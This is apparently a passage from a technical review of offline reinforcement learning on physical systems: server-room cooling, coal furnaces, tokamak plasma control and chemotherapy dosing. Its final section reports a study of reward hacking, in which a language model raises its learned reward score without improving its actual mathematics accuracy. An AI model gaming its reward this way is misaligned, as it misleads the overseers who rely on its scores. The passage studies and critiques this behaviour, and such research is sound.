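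Zhan and colleagues gave their policy control of a room's cooling units in stages because the data centre's operator insisted. The policy first ran 4 of the 11 units, then 6, then all 11. They had also built a small testbed with 22 servers to compare methods that a production site would never allow. In those tests, conservative Q-learning (CQL), a widely used pessimistic method, saved energy but let the air get too warm, so even methods known for being cautious need to be tested.

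It is clearer that the policy saves energy than how much it saves. The highest figure, 21%, comes from a single 24-hour run in November, which the researchers compared with the old controller's performance in May. Server loads were similar in the two periods, but the water entering the units may have differed. In a fairer comparison, the researchers ran the policy for two weeks in June and the old controller for the next two weeks. The policy used less cooling energy at every level of server load, and both controllers kept the cold air below its 25 °C limit.

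The policy's training objective contains no uncertainty estimate. The policy stays close to logged actions, and an extra term penalises actions for which the model's forward and backward predictions are inconsistent. The result therefore provides little evidence about penalties on ensemble disagreement.

### Coal furnaces and fusion plasma

DeepThermal, which *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) cites, also uses offline learning to optimise combustion in coal-fired power stations. It learns a simulator of combustion from a plant's log, then trains a policy on logged and simulated steps. It discards simulated steps where a small change in the input would change the prediction a lot, using this sensitivity as its uncertainty estimate. Four plants in China put the system into service, and tests showed better combustion efficiency. Coal quality and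 load also affect efficiency, so measuring the gain precisely would require alternating between controllers, as in the server room.

The DIII-D tokamak in San Diego is a harder case. A tokamak confines hot plasma in a ring with magnetic fields, and the plasma's rotation speed affects its stability. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026), Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues trained a policy to control that speed at 33 points between the plasma's core and edge. The policy sets the power and torque of particle beams, the supply of gas and the microwave heating.

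Sonker and colleagues trained 25 networks on about 18,000 past plasma experiments, each lasting around four seconds. Each rollout used one randomly chosen network, so the policy had to perform well under all of them. They did not penalize uncertainty. They assume that the real plasma's behavior falls within the range of the networks, as Bayesian planners do.

This policy was chosen because it had the lowest tracking error in simulation, 29.5, against 33.0 for MOBILE and 84.6 for MOPO. The paper attributes the poor results of other methods to penalties that made the policies too cautious. But the same 25 networks were used to train and test the policies, so a policy that exploited an error shared by all 25 would also have scored well.

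*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (Bao, Sonker and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark for DIII-D, used one ensemble to generate the log and test the policies, while each model-based method trained its own ensemble on that log. MOPO came close behind RAMBO and COMBO at controlling rotation, and all three clearly beat the model-free methods. The data and test conditions also differed from those in the earlier work, so the two rankings don't show whether penalties help on DIII-D.

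A person cannot approve an action every 20 milliseconds, and searching through rollouts at each step would also be too slow. The team therefore put its safeguards in place before the experiment. It started from the settings of an earlier experiment with stable, well-understood conditions. In training, it used only target speeds that other experiments in the same session had reached.

The live measurements also differed from the training data. The log contained smooth estimates that software reconstructed after each experiment, while the running policy received noisier estimates from another neural network. The team tried training on the noisier estimates, but the model learned poorly, so they added artificial noise to the policy's inputs instead. Shadow mode can reveal such a mismatch before the policy takes control. Sonker and colleagues describe the results on the machine as promising,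 and Bao and colleagues call policies trained this way effective on DIII-D.

| System | Learned model | Use of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Google cooling, 2018 | Predicts energy use and temperature | Discards low-confidence actions |
| Zhan and colleagues, 2024 trials | Supplies the representation for learning action values | None in the training objective |
| DeepThermal | Simulates combustion | Discards unreliable simulated steps |
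| DIII-D | 25 networks simulate the plasma | Trains across all the networks, with no penalty |

None of the four relied on subtracting λu from the reward. The main evidence for that method on physical machines is still the walking-robot study, which used λ = 1.0.

### Drug dosing

Medicine has plenty of logged data but far less evidence from learned policies in use. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments*, a 2021 master's thesis, combined MOPO with CQL and trained the result on hospital records of colon cancer patients. The state included tumour size and side effects, and the actions were doses of several drugs. The evaluation compared the recommended doses with those doctors had given, over up to six treatment cycles. The thesis concludes that the system could support junior oncologists.

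Comparing the recommended doses with the doctors' doses cannot show whether patients would do better. A matching dose means only that the policy has imitated the doctor. When the doses differ, the record does not contain the outcome of the recommended one, so the predicted benefit depends on a model trained on the same records, one version of which covered 27 patients. Doctors also act on things they do not record, and whoever designs the reward has to decide how much extra nausea or nerve damage to accept for a smaller tumour. Zhan and colleagues found in six hours on 22 servers that CQL overheated the room, but no equivalent testbed exists for patients.

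The missing evidence is a prospective trial that randomly assigns patients to ordinary care or to care with the policy's advice. Such a trial would need about 1,250 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in survival from 70% to 75%. The thesis reports no trial, and the sepsis results of Pace and colleagues come from a benchmark and existing health records.

A hospital could still introduce the policy in stages. In shadow mode, specialists would review the cases where the policy and the doctor disagree most, without knowing which dose was the policy's. In the approval stage, the doctor would make every decision, so a trial would measure how the policy's advice affects doctors rather than how the policy performs alone. Giving the policy more authority would be hard to justify without such a trial.

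### New data brings exploration back

Each week of service adds records of what the new policy did, which can be used for retraining. If the policy is confined to openings between 35% and 50%, those records contain no data about 20%. Someone would have to try 20% to learn whether it is safe, and offline learning was meant to avoid that kind of exploration.

The monitor also affects the new data. If the old controller takes over whenever the room starts to warm, the new log will contain few failures, like the log of a careful operator. The designer should therefore record every handover and its cause. A retrained policy is a new policy, so it needs new thresholds and another pass through the stages, perhaps a shorter one, with the previous policy as a fallback.

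When a policy continues learning after offline training, its designers have to choose how much of the original caution to keep. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the most cautious policy did best when the simulated robot's task stayed the same, but the most optimistic one did best when gravity, friction and the reward changed.

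Their method, HiP3, therefore trains a pool of policies offline, ranging from cautious to optimistic, and chooses among them at every step. It gives each policy the score

score = predicted reward in this state + ω · uncertainty of that prediction

and runs the one with the highest score. Suppose a familiar policy has a predicted reward of −1.9 and a bonus of 0.1, while a rarely used one has −2.3 and a bonus of 0.6. The scores are −1.8 and −1.7, so HiP3 runs the rarely used policy although it expects a worse result. Like SOOPER, it rewards uncertainty in order to learn.

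HiP3 averaged 88.6 on unchanged tasks and 77.3 on changed ones. The next-best method in the main comparison, MBPO, scored 71.9 and 59.4 without any offline training, so starting from a single offline policy did not guarantee an advantage.

These figures are weak evidence of safety. Each robot learned online for 100,000 steps, which would take almost a year in the server room, and the robots' performance dropped at first. HiP3 also ranked its candidate policies by running them on the new task. On four tasks, ranking the candidates with fitted Q evaluation instead lowered the average score from 82.1 to 78.4, a small loss if each trial run carries a risk. For the server room, a method with an explicit safety budget and a fallback, such as SOOPER, is a better starting point.

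### Caution that may backfire

Offline caution might also make later learning more vulnerable to a faulty reward. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report this in *Pessimism's Paradox* for a language model trained to reason. They first trained the model offline on pairs of answers, using another AI model's ratings to mark the better answer in each pair. A setting, β, controlled how strongly this training kept the model near its original behaviour. They then trained it online, using the average score of three learned reward models, and measured its true accuracy on school mathematics problems.

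The concern is *reward hacking*, in which a learner raises its score without improving at the task. It resembles model exploitation, except that the faulty model predicts rewards instead of next states. The damage measure adds up the periods in which the learned score rose more than true accuracy, relative to their starting levels. Damage was greatest after the most cautious offline training, at 145.8 for the highest β, compared with 43.0 for the middle one and 31.1 for the lowest.

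The evidence is weak. Three settings would fall into this order by chance one time in six. The penalty during online training also got stronger as β rose, so the experiment did not change offline caution alone. For most of the run, the learned score had risen less than true accuracy, and the damage measure does not count those periods.

Sahoo and colleagues' explanation also has problems. They suggest that cautious training makes the model's answers less varied, which leaves online training fewer ways to improve except by exploiting the reward models. But the model's word choices were almost equally varied at all three settings, and the derivation in their appendix implies that variety should increase with β, the opposite of their claim. Disagreement among the reward models did rise, from 1.80 to 2.09.

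The result is a reason to test the usual assumption that a cautious start makes later learning safe, but it does not justify weaker penalties in the server room, where the reward comes from meters and thermometers. If a designer plans to keep training after deployment, the candidates should include policies trained with at least two values of λ. During each update, staff should compare the score the policy is maximising with an independent measure, such as the electricity bill or the number of temperature alarms. If the score improves while that measure gets worse, they should return to the previous policy.
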